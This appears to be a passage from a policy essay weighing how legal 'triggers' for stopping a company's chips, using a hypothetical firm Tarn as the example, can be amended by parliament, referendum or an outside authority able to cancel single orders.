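Amending the triggers is a good remedy for honest mistakes if it can be done quickly enough. Suppose a badly worded trigger causes two needless stops a year, each costing $1 billion. The mistake costs about $1 billion if parliament can correct it in six months, but $6 billion if the correction requires a referendum and takes three years. This is another reason to keep the triggers open to ordinary revision even if the power itself is hard to abolish, although Tarn will then lobby over the triggers.

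The reply does not work when parliament cannot control the mechanism. If Tarn's chips need signatures from a foreign government, parliament can repeal its own law and the chips still won't run without those signatures. Anyone designing such a lock would have to include a way for the public to change it, and Tarn would look for a way to use that too.

Public amendment is also weak protection against deliberate misuse, because the government that abuses the power may lead the majority needed to amend it. A judge gave Anthropic relief from only one of the two designations. A company in that position needs someone outside the government who can cancel a single order within days. Tarn would sometimes persuade that person to cancel a justified order. But without a way to cancel single orders, one disastrous mistake could turn Tarn's customers against the whole power, and they would have far more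 votes than Tarn.
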